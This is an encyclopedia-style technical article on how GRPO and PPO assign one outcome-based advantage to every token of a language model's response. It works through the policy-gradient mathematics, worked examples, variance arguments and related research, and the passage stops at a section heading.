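# Uniform advantage broadcasting across tokens in GRPO and PPO for language models

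## Training a language model on one score per response

Uniform advantage broadcasting, a common practice in reinforcement learning for language models, scores a whole response once and applies the resulting number to every token in it. A solution to a math problem can contain thousands of tokens, a few of them decisive and many of them filler. If the final answer is right, the rule raises the probability of every token with the same weight, and if the answer is wrong, it lowers them all. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, works this way. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older related algorithm, departs partly from the rule because it adds a critic, a second model that predicts the reward from each point in the response.

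### From tokens to a reward

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it reaches a special end token or a length limit. The generated text is called a response. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give different responses. Reinforcement learning needs this variety because it works by comparing responses.

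In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026), the situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each chosen token is simply appended to the text, so the only randomness is in sampling the tokens. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is the sum of their log probabilities.

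Each response then needs a score, which a small program can compute when the problem has a definite answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek-AI, describes two such checks. In math, the model has to give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. In competitive programming, a program runs the submitted code against test cases. This kind of score is called an outcome reward. It is given once, after the last token, and is typically 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added a reward of equal weight for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags, which is also computed on the finished text.

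When a program cannot judge a response, as with helpfulness, developers train a separate neural network on pairs of better and worse responses and use its output as the score. DeepSeek did not use such networks in its reasoning training because it found that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit their errors. Broadcasting works the same way regardless of where the score comes from, as long as there is one score per response.

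### The policy gradient, the baseline and the advantage

Training should change the model's weights so that its average reward goes up. The policy gradient gives the direction of that change:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(q,o)\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights and $J$ the average reward. The prompt is $q$, the response $o$ has $|o|$ tokens, and $r(q,o)$ is its reward. The probability the policy gives the $t$-th token after the prompt and the earlier tokens is $\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. Training samples responses and raises the log-probability of each token in a response in proportion to that response's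 reward.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, interprets the expression as two factors, the direction that makes an action more likely and how good the action turned out to be. The logarithm comes from calculating how average reward changes with the weights. Average reward is the sum of probability times reward over all possible responses. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the change in a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the change in $\log p$. Sampling already produces each response with frequency $p$, so the program only has to compute the change in $\log p$.

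Applied as written, though, the formula works badly on small samples. Suppose a prompt is so easy that all of the model's responses earn a reward of 1. The formula then pushes up the probability of every token in every sampled response. Because the probabilities at each point must sum to 1, this pushes down the probabilities of the other tokens. These effects cancel over infinitely many samples but not over sixteen, so the model drifts towards whatever wording it happened to sample.

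The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward on that prompt. A response whose reward equals the baseline then has no effect. Subtracting $b$ changes the noise in the update but not its average, provided that $b$ does not depend on the token drawn. Averaged over all possible next tokens, the extra term is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of their probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. Lambert notes that the noise is worse with sparse rewards, where each sample gets 0 or 1, and that even a crude baseline such as a batch average helps a good deal.

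*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines the advantage of an action as the expected total reward after taking that action in a given situation, minus the expected total reward from the situation itself. If a model halfway through a proof has a 25% chance of finishing correctly, and the next token raises that chance to 40%, the token's advantage is 0.15. Nobody knows these chances exactly, so every practical algorithm estimates the advantage, and the algorithms differ mostly in how they do it.

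### From REINFORCE to GRPO

The basic method dates to Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced REINFORCE, a class of algorithms that adjust a network's weights along the gradient of expected reward. The update rule already included a baseline. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues proposed generalized advantage estimation, which combines a critic's predictions over many steps into an estimate for each action, and used it to train simulated robots to walk. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which adds a simple limit on how far one batch of samples can move the policy. PPO became the standard algorithm for training chat assistants on human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the critic, typically a model about as large as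 the policy, and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. A year later *DeepSeek-R1* applied GRPO to a large base model with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. During training, that model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

The approach spread quickly. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls GRPO "particularly popular with reasoning tasks". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), since updated to cover work from 2026, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral among the models trained with GRPO or a modified form of it.

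### The GRPO objective

*DeepSeekMath* writes the quantity that GRPO maximizes as a single long expression. It is easier to read in steps: a value $\ell_{i,t}$ for each token, the mean $L_i$ of those values over one response, and the mean of $L_i$ over the responses to a prompt. The symbol $\rho_{i,t}$ is shorthand for a ratio that the original writes out:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+L_2+\dots+L_G}{G}\right]$$

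$$L_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}^{\text{old}}}$$

The symbols mean:

- $q$ is a prompt from the training set, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and over the responses sampled for them.
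- $o_1,\dots,o_G$ is the group, the $G$ responses sampled for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16.
- $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token.
- $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that generated the group, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy now in training.
- $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to token $o_{i,t}$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $p_{i,t}^{\text{old}}$ is the probability that $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ gave it.
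- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio, the new policy's probability for a token divided by the old policy's.
- $\hat A_{i,t}$ is the estimated advantage.
- $\varepsilon$ is the clip range, the distance from 1 that the ratio may move before clipping sets in.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier copy of the model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

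Training often takes several steps on one batch of samples, and the ratio corrects for the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the responses. Without clipping, the ratio can also lead to very large updates. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.50. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the new probability passes 0.60, so the gradient for that token falls to zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient falls to zero once the new probability drops below 0.40. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient nonzero when an earlier step has moved the token's probability in the wrong direction.

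Clipping mattered a great deal in the original PPO experiments. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit. In GRPO it often matters less. On the first step after sampling, every probability ratio equals 1, so nothing is clipped and the gradient of the advantage term is the plain policy gradient, averaged over tokens instead of summed. *DeepSeekMath* took only one update per batch of samples. *DeepSeek-R1* split each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 parts and passed over them once, and in the first reinforcement-learning stage for the full R1 model it set $\varepsilon$ to 10. Because the ratio cannot be negative, clipping at that setting could only affect a token that had become more than eleven times as likely.

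The factor $1/|o_i|$ averages over the tokens of each response, and $1/G$ averages over the group. This is one of several averaging conventions in use.

The advantage itself comes from the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of the group, which have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, estimating the expected reward on that prompt by sampling, whereas PPO trains a critic. Because the mean includes the response's own reward, the baseline depends slightly on the tokens drawn, but the effect is small. Lambert shows that, before division by the standard deviation, the advantage is $(G-1)/G$ times what it would be with a baseline computed from the other responses alone. The factor is 15/16 for a group of sixteen.

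Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With 8 correct, the values are 1 and −1. With only one correct, it gets 3.87 and the rest get −0.26. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses fail or nearly all succeed. Lambert describes this as a bias, but one that may be worth having when a single success on a hard problem is the most useful response in the batch. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

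### The missing token index

In the last equation, the advantage on the left has two indices, $i$ for the response and $t$ for the token, but $t$ does not appear on the right. *DeepSeekMath* therefore sets the advantage of every token in a response to the response's normalized reward. *DeepSeek-R1* drops the token index and writes $A_i$.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, a variant in which the token index matters. A reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it, so early and late tokens can receive different advantages. An outcome reward gives only one score, at the end of the response, so every token receives the same advantage.

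The probability ratio, the clipping and the penalty for leaving the reference model do vary from token to token. The first two depend on how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, and the penalty depends on how far it has moved from the reference model's value. Wang and colleagues combine all of these into a single coefficient on each token's gradient, but none of them measures whether the token helped. Their effects mostly vanish on the first gradient step after sampling, because the ratio is then exactly 1 and, Lambert reports, many developers of reasoning models switch the penalty off. Only the advantage carries information about success, and Mishra and colleagues prove that with an outcome reward it is the same at every position in a response. They call this a credit assignment failure, since GRPO separates good responses from bad ones but cannot separate the step that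 solved the problem from the preamble around it. In the later part of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, responses could run to 65,536 tokens, with the same $A_i$ for every token.

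## Why one advantage for every token is right on average and noisy in each sample

Under simple conditions, giving every token the same advantage gives exactly the same average update as perfect credit for each token would. The update from any single response is noisy, because most of a token's advantage reflects the effects of the other tokens.

### The average update

A token cannot affect rewards that arrived before it, so policy-gradient methods often weight each token by its reward-to-go, the reward still to come, instead of the total reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the earlier rewards are already fixed when the model samples the token. An outcome reward arrives only after the last token, so without discounting (shrinking rewards that lie further ahead),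 the reward-to-go is the same number $R$ at every token. Subtracting a baseline $b$ gives every token the advantage estimate $R-b$.

To compare this estimate with the truth, let $V_t$ be the expected reward once the response contains its first $t$ tokens. With a reward of 1 or 0, $V_t$ is the chance of success at that point. $V_0$ belongs to the bare prompt, and $V_T$, after the last of $T$ tokens, equals $R$ because nothing remains to chance. Each new token simply joins the end of the text, so its true advantage is the change it makes:

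$$A_t=V_t-V_{t-1}$$

Now fix the text before position $t$ and consider one token drawn there. The model could finish the response in many ways, and the rewards of those endings average $V_t$. The broadcast number therefore averages $V_t-b$, which has two parts:

$$V_t-b=A_t+(V_{t-1}-b)$$

The part in brackets depends only on the text before position $t$, so it is the same whichever token the model draws. A constant of this kind cancels from the average update, just as a baseline does, because the probabilities of the candidate tokens always sum to 1. Only the true advantage remains:

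$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\big]$$

The equation holds at every position, so it also holds for the sum over positions, which is the policy gradient.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar derivation in which the baseline may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not on the token it applies to. $V_{t-1}$ would therefore be a valid baseline, and it would remove the leftover part completely. GRPO has no estimate of $V_{t-1}$, so it uses one number for the whole response and relies on the leftover part cancelling on average.

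The result also covers some cases in which individual tokens have their own rewards. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that the response's score alone is enough for an unbiased gradient whenever that score is the sum of the token rewards, discounted or not.

### What the broadcast number contains

Adding up the true advantages of all the tokens in a response gives a simple result, because each $V_t$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

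$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t=(V_1-V_0)+(V_2-V_1)+\dots+(V_T-V_{T-1})=R-V_0$$

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive this telescoping identity for any setting where an action fully determines what comes next. When chance also affects what comes next, as in a lottery draw, they add a second set of terms for luck. Plain text generation doesn't need these terms, so a response's token choices account for all of the difference between its result and the prompt's average.

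With a baseline of $V_0$, the broadcast number is therefore the sum of everybody's advantages. From the point of view of the token at position $t$,

$$R-V_0=A_t+\sum_{s\neq t}A_s$$

so the token gets its own advantage plus everyone else's. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, split the update in the same way and call the second term "aliased credit". They assume that some such split exists. The telescoping identity supplies it exactly.

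For example, a model might solve a prompt half the time, so $V_0=0.5$. In one four-token response, it opens with filler, picks a good method, makes a mistake and gives a wrong answer.

| Token | Chance before | Chance after | True advantage | Broadcast advantage | Part due to the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler opening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Good method | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
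| Slip | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The true advantages add up to −0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the baseline of 0.5. Broadcasting assigns −0.5 to each token. The update therefore makes the good method less likely, although choosing it was the best thing the model did. The slip receives its true advantage only because the other three advantages sum to zero.

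Averaging over many samples corrects the error. The model succeeds 80% of the time after choosing the good method, so in ten responses that use it, the method receives +0.5 about eight times and −0.5 about twice. The average is +0.3, the method's true advantage.

The slip's average advantage is wrong, but the error is harmless. Responses that continue from the slip succeed 30% of the time, so it gets −0.2 on average, while its true advantage is −0.5. The difference of 0.3 is the gain from the good method, which is included in the average for every token at this position. Suppose the model slips one time in six and otherwise has a 0.9 chance of success, which averages to the 0.8 it had before this token. The alternative then gets +0.4 on average instead of its true +0.1, which is also 0.3 too high. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, adding the same amount to every candidate's advantage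 doesn't change the average update, and the slip still loses probability to the alternative at the correct rate.

### Incidental tokens

Long responses contain many tokens like the filler opening in the example. A token is incidental if the chance of success is the same whichever token the model draws at that position, which means $V_t$ is the same for every candidate at position $t$. Since $V_{t-1}$ is the average of $V_t$ over the candidates, the two are equal, and every candidate has a true advantage of zero. By the cancellation above, the average update to the choice of token is also zero.

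Whether a choice is incidental depends on what the current model does after the token, not on how important the token looks. Opening with "First" or "Let me" is incidental only if the model does equally well after both. "Let me check" may look like padding, but it is not incidental if it leads the model to find its mistakes. It is also not enough for one token to have an advantage of zero, because its probability can still move as the probabilities of better and worse alternatives change.

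To test individual tokens, Li, Kang and colleagues took a correct response, replaced one token with the model's second choice, and let the model finish by always taking its most probable token. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the original token as a causal pivot, and otherwise as noise. This test is cruder than the definition because a single continuation either succeeds or fails, so it can easily miss a token that moves the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6.

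An incidental token is still updated in individual samples, even when those updates average to zero. In the example the opening gets −0.5, and in a successful response it would get +0.5. Li, Kang and colleagues point out that the average size of the update at such a position is still positive, because the advantage varies with the other tokens and the model's log-probability has a gradient there too. In a finite run these random updates need not cancel, and they can add up to a drift.

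### How the noise grows and shrinks

The advantages of different tokens in a response are uncorrelated, because each one averages zero given everything before it, so the variance of the reward is the sum of their variances. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a more general form of this decomposition. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, the reward has a variance of 0.25. If 1,000 tokens contributed equally, each advantage would have a variance of 0.00025, or a typical size of about 0.016, while the broadcast number would be 0.5 or −0.5. In real responses, a few tokens have large advantages and most have almost none, so the broadcast number is furthest off for the tokens that have little effect on the reward.

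The size of the update grows with length too. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$. Each $g_t$ averages zero given the earlier text, so in a sum over the response the cross terms vanish on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t\|^2$$

The sum grows like a random walk. If a response is four times as long, the squared length of the sum is about four times as large, so the sum is typically twice as long. On the 50% prompt, the broadcast advantage always has a size of 0.5, so the update grows in the same proportion. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify the two main sources of noise in the gradient as this growth and a reward that arrives only at the end and scales every token alike.

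*VL Norm* (2025) measured the growth directly by sampling 128 responses to one math question, computing the gradient for each, and recording its squared distance from the average gradient. That distance grew roughly linearly with response length. The same pattern appeared for two other questions, and for weights in a middle layer as well as the last one. Three questions is a small sample, but the result matches what the calculation predicts.

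Not every token adds the same amount. For a model choosing among tokens with probabilities $\pi(v)$, Li, Xu and colleagues approximate the squared gradient of the drawn token $y$ by

$$\hat w=1-2\pi(y)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2$$

The squared length of the gradient of the drawn token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 0.5 if the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the drawn token has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has 0.01, it is 0.0002. The noise therefore comes mostly from points where more than one token is likely, including choices of wording that don't affect the answer. Padding a response with almost certain tokens adds little noise.

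Averaging over $N$ independent responses divides the variance by $N$ and the typical error by $\sqrt N$, so keeping the error constant takes about twice as many responses when they are twice as long. Smaller advantages also take more samples to detect. In the example, the broadcast number for the good method is +0.5 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 otherwise. Its mean is 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so averaging over sixteen responses that contain the method reduces the error to 0.1. A token that only raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.51 would have to appear in about 2,500 responses before the error was as small as its advantage. No single group is that large, so small advantages can be distinguished from noise only over many prompts and training steps.

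A better baseline can also reduce noise without more responses. Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the group's plain average with a weighted average that varies by token position. A response counts for more at position $t$ if its tokens up to that point have produced larger gradients. With groups of 4, the method matched the performance of groups of 32 and cut the number of generated tokens by over 65%. In their runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, other methods learned normally and then collapsed as gradients surged, while theirs stayed stable. This shows that the noise is a practical problem, but the method does not find the decisive token. It subtracts the same baseline from every response in the group at a given position, so a good step at position 300 of one successful response still gets the same advantage as a bad step at position 300 of another.

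### When the result is exact

The derivation needs a baseline that does not depend on the token drawn. GRPO's group mean does depend on it, but Lambert calculates that this only shrinks every advantage to $(G-1)/G$ of its value under the leave-one-out baseline used by the RLOO algorithm, which is the average reward of the other responses. Liu and colleagues point out that the learning rate can compensate for this factor. The factor would matter only if group sizes differed between prompts, because some prompts would then count slightly more than others.

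Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a real departure. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, work out its effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $\hat\rho$ be the fraction of correct responses in the group, and let $\hat\nabla_+$ and $\hat\nabla_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong responses. Leaving out constant factors, the two updates are

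$$\text{RLOO: }\ \hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)\,[\hat\nabla_+-\hat\nabla_-]\qquad\text{GRPO: }\ \sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}\,[\hat\nabla_+-\hat\nabla_-]$$

RLOO and GRPO give each prompt's update the same direction but a different weight. When half the group is correct, the weight is 0.25 under RLOO and 0.5 under GRPO. When one response in sixteen is correct, the weights are 0.059 and 0.242, so this harder prompt counts for about 23% as much as the evenly split one under RLOO and 48% as much under GRPO. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, with many responses per prompt, GRPO in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$ instead of the success rate $\rho$. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so an extra percentage point of success raises the objective more on a prompt that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

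For a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the average update in exactly the right direction at any group size. Averaged over the other responses in the group, a correct response gets one fixed advantage and a wrong response gets a lower one. These two values can be written as a constant plus a multiple of the reward, and the constant cancels in the average update. The average update to an incidental token is therefore still zero. The division does change how much each prompt counts. With graded rewards, it can also distort the differences between responses, which may change the direction of the update.

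The equality also assumes that the update comes from the policy that generated the responses, before clipping has any effect, and that every token has the same weight. The original GRPO violates the last condition because it divides each response's loss by its length.

### Uniform credit and the rank of the gradient

Mishra and colleagues argue that uniform credit adds noise and also leaves the gradient with very few directions in which to move the model. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so that number factors out of the sum over tokens. Each response then contributes a single direction, the one that makes the whole text more likely, multiplied by its advantage.

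To see how varied these contributions are, they trained Nemotron-4B, an Nvidia model, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They used groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses and three random seeds. Every 50 steps they took selected layers, wrote each response's contribution as one row of a table, and computed the table's singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. From these they calculated an effective rank:

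$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The effective rank is 1 if all rows lie along one line, and it equals the number of rows if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. It was about 2 for every group size. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a GRPO step moves the model along only about two directions, however many responses it uses, and they call credit assignment the bottleneck for multi-step reasoning.

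The measurement does not support that much. With two responses the table has two rows, so an effective rank of 2 is the maximum and shows no collapse. The result for eight responses is more interesting, but its cause is unclear. One explanation from Mishra and colleagues is that advantages in a group sum to zero. This limits the weights but not the directions. In a group with both right and wrong answers, every advantage is nonzero, and eight responses could still supply eight independent rows. Mishra and colleagues also hypothesize that responses to the same prompt resemble each other and so push in similar directions. Token-by-token credit might produce the same clustering, but they did not train a model that way for comparison. Larger groups also learned faster in their runs, although the effective rank stayed the same.

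Their objection to GRPO in multi-turn tasks has a similar gap. When a task gives a reward at each turn, the advantage GRPO assigns to a late turn includes the rewards from earlier turns, plus the change in the model's expected future reward since the start. Mishra and colleagues call this a bias that grows with each turn, and it does bias the estimated advantage of the turn. But both terms are fixed before the model acts in that turn, so they count as constants in the cancellation argument. They make the gradient noisier without changing its average.

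Li, Kang and colleagues provide better evidence of how much uniform credit lowers accuracy. Their method masks each token in turn and measures how far the model's predicted answer shifts. It then raises the advantage of influential tokens and lowers that of the others, while keeping the total fixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, trained with groups of 8 and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, the average score over several math benchmarks rose from 51.3 with ordinary GRPO to 53.7. On a version of the model specialized in math, it rose from 57.3 to 59.5. Giving each token a random weight between 0 and 1 instead barely changed the scores, which were 51.1 and 56.8. This matches the theory, since weights unrelated to the tokens shrink the average update without changing its direction.

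Masking gained about two points but made training take 4.2 times as long per token. A faster approximation cut this to 1.4 times and kept most of the gain. The weights were also easy to get wrong. A variant of the faster method that only raised the weights of influential tokens became unstable and scored 61.3 on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 75.8 for ordinary GRPO. Because such weights depend on the token drawn, the gradient estimate is also no longer guaranteed to be correct on average. On this evidence, uniform credit lowers accuracy somewhat, but GRPO still learns well.

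### Credit by contrast between responses

GRPO gives decisive tokens and filler the same advantage within one response, but comparing responses across a group can sometimes separate them. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) starts from the fact that responses to the same prompt often begin with the same tokens and then diverge. A token in a shared prefix follows the same text in every response that contains it, so the gradient of its log-probability is the same each time and the advantages of those responses add up.

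Suppose ten responses all begin with the same opening. Five continue with the good method and four of those succeed. The other five try something else and only one succeeds. The group mean is 0.5, so each correct response broadcasts +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5:

- The opening gets five times +0.5 and five times −0.5, which is exactly 0.
- The good method gets four times +0.5 and once −0.5, an average of +0.3 per response.
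- The alternative gets once +0.5 and four times −0.5, an average of −0.3 per response.

Although uniform broadcasting gives every token in a response the same advantage, the net update across the group singles out the choice that affected the reward. Sullivan and Koller prove that, with equal token weights and a single update per batch, GRPO's objective for a group equals one in which each shared token gets the average reward of the responses that share it, minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO with an outcome reward then works like a process reward model, which scores the steps of a response, except that it estimates the scores from the group's own results. For tokens common to the whole group, the average reward is the group mean, so their updates cancel completely in every sampled group. Unequal weights, such as those from dividing by response length, undo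 the cancellation.

The pushes on an incidental token are guaranteed to cancel only on average. If all ten responses in a group open with "First", the pushes on that token cancel exactly. If six open with "First" and four with "Let me", and the choice is incidental, each opening gets a push that depends on chance and averages to zero only over many groups.

Sullivan and Koller's theorem is correct, but it does not make GRPO's gradient any less noisy, because it rewrites the same update in another form. It also gives extra credit only where responses overlap. Once a response diverges from all the others, every later token gets the plain outcome reward, even if it is a mistake. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses, and all 1,100 groups of thirty-six, had shared prefixes beyond what the whole group had in common. But two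 responses that start with the same word are enough for a group to be counted. The share of tokens inside shared prefixes is more informative, and it rose sharply as accuracy leveled off and the model's responses became more alike.

Mishra and colleagues' theorem is therefore compatible with this one. They prove that credit is uniform within each response, but their further claim that GRPO does not distinguish between a response's tokens when assigning credit fails once the update includes the whole group. Tokens in the same response can then receive different net pushes, depending on which other responses share them.

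Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the rule they found, because a prefix shared by many responses has a proportionally larger effect. In their example, one response in a group earns the top reward, but two others that share its opening fail. The opening's average is 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so GRPO lowers the probability of the opening and of the best response. This is the right estimate for a policy gradient, because the current model does worse than average after that opening, and the average is correct only when each prefix counts as often as the model produces it. Their modified algorithm, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses sharing it, so it optimizes a different objective. It still did better than standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons of model, setting and benchmark, and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps on average.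 The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on a single dataset.

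## How PPO's critic changes the advantage of each token

GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO with a critic compares the outcome with a separate prediction at each position, so the advantage usually differs from token to token. How much it differs depends on the critic and on the settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which developers copy a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the predicted reward. PPO trains this critic alongside the policy by reducing the squared difference between its prediction at every token and the response's final reward. Every token in a response has the same target, so the critic also learns from a broadcast number. It can learn that one partial solution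 is more promising than another only from many responses.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Let $\hat V_t$ be the critic's prediction after the first $t$ tokens, and let $r_t$ be the reward that arrives with token $t$. An outcome reward makes $r_t$ zero until the last token, where $r_T=R$. No reward remains after that, so $\hat V_T=0$. PPO first computes how much each token changed the outlook:

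$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V_t-\hat V_{t-1}$$

The generalized advantage estimate (GAE) of Schulman and colleagues then adds up these changes from token $t$ to the end, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots+(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\delta_T$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ sets how much the later changes count. Both lie between 0 and 1. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma=1$ because the only reward comes at the end. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 1,000 tokens away would shrink to about 0.00004 of its size, so the result would have little effect on how the model learns to write the opening of a long solution.

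With $\gamma=1$, the advantage of token $t$ at $\lambda=1$ is $R-\hat V_{t-1}$, because the intermediate predictions cancel. At $\lambda=0$, it is the change in the critic's prediction from that token alone, which is $\hat V_t-\hat V_{t-1}$, or $R-\hat V_{T-1}$ for the last token. The table applies both formulas to the earlier four-token response, in which the chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and finally 0, assuming a perfect critic.

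| Token | Broadcast | PPO, $\lambda=1$ | PPO, $\lambda=0.95$ | PPO, $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler opening | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.42 | 0 |
| Good method | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 | +0.3 |
| Slip | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.79 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.3 |

With a perfect critic, $\lambda=0$ isolates each token and gives its true advantage. Setting $\lambda=1$ removes only the noise from earlier tokens. The prediction $V_{t-1}$ already reflects everything those tokens did, so subtracting it leaves

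$$R-V_{t-1}=A_t+\sum_{s>t}A_s$$

whereas the broadcast number includes the advantages of all the other tokens. The filler opening still gets −0.5 because no tokens precede it. The slip gets −0.8 because the estimate includes the −0.3 of the wrong answer that followed. Over many responses, though, $\lambda=1$ treats the slip correctly. It gets +0.2 in the 30% of cases that still succeed and −0.8 in the rest. The average is −0.5, its true advantage, compared with −0.2 under broadcasting.

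If 1,000 tokens contributed equally to the outcome, a perfect critic at $\lambda=1$ would remove none of the noise in the first token's advantage and nearly all of the noise in the last token's, which would cut the total variance by about half. The critic helps more when the decisive step comes early. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a five-step solution to an algebra problem that the model solves 40% of the time. The second step, which expands a product, raises the chance of success to 100%, and the other four steps leave it unchanged. Broadcasting gives all five steps an advantage of +0.6. A perfect critic gives +0.6 to the first two steps and 0 to the rest at $\lambda=1$, and +0.6 to the second step alone at $\lambda=0$.

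### The trade between bias and variance

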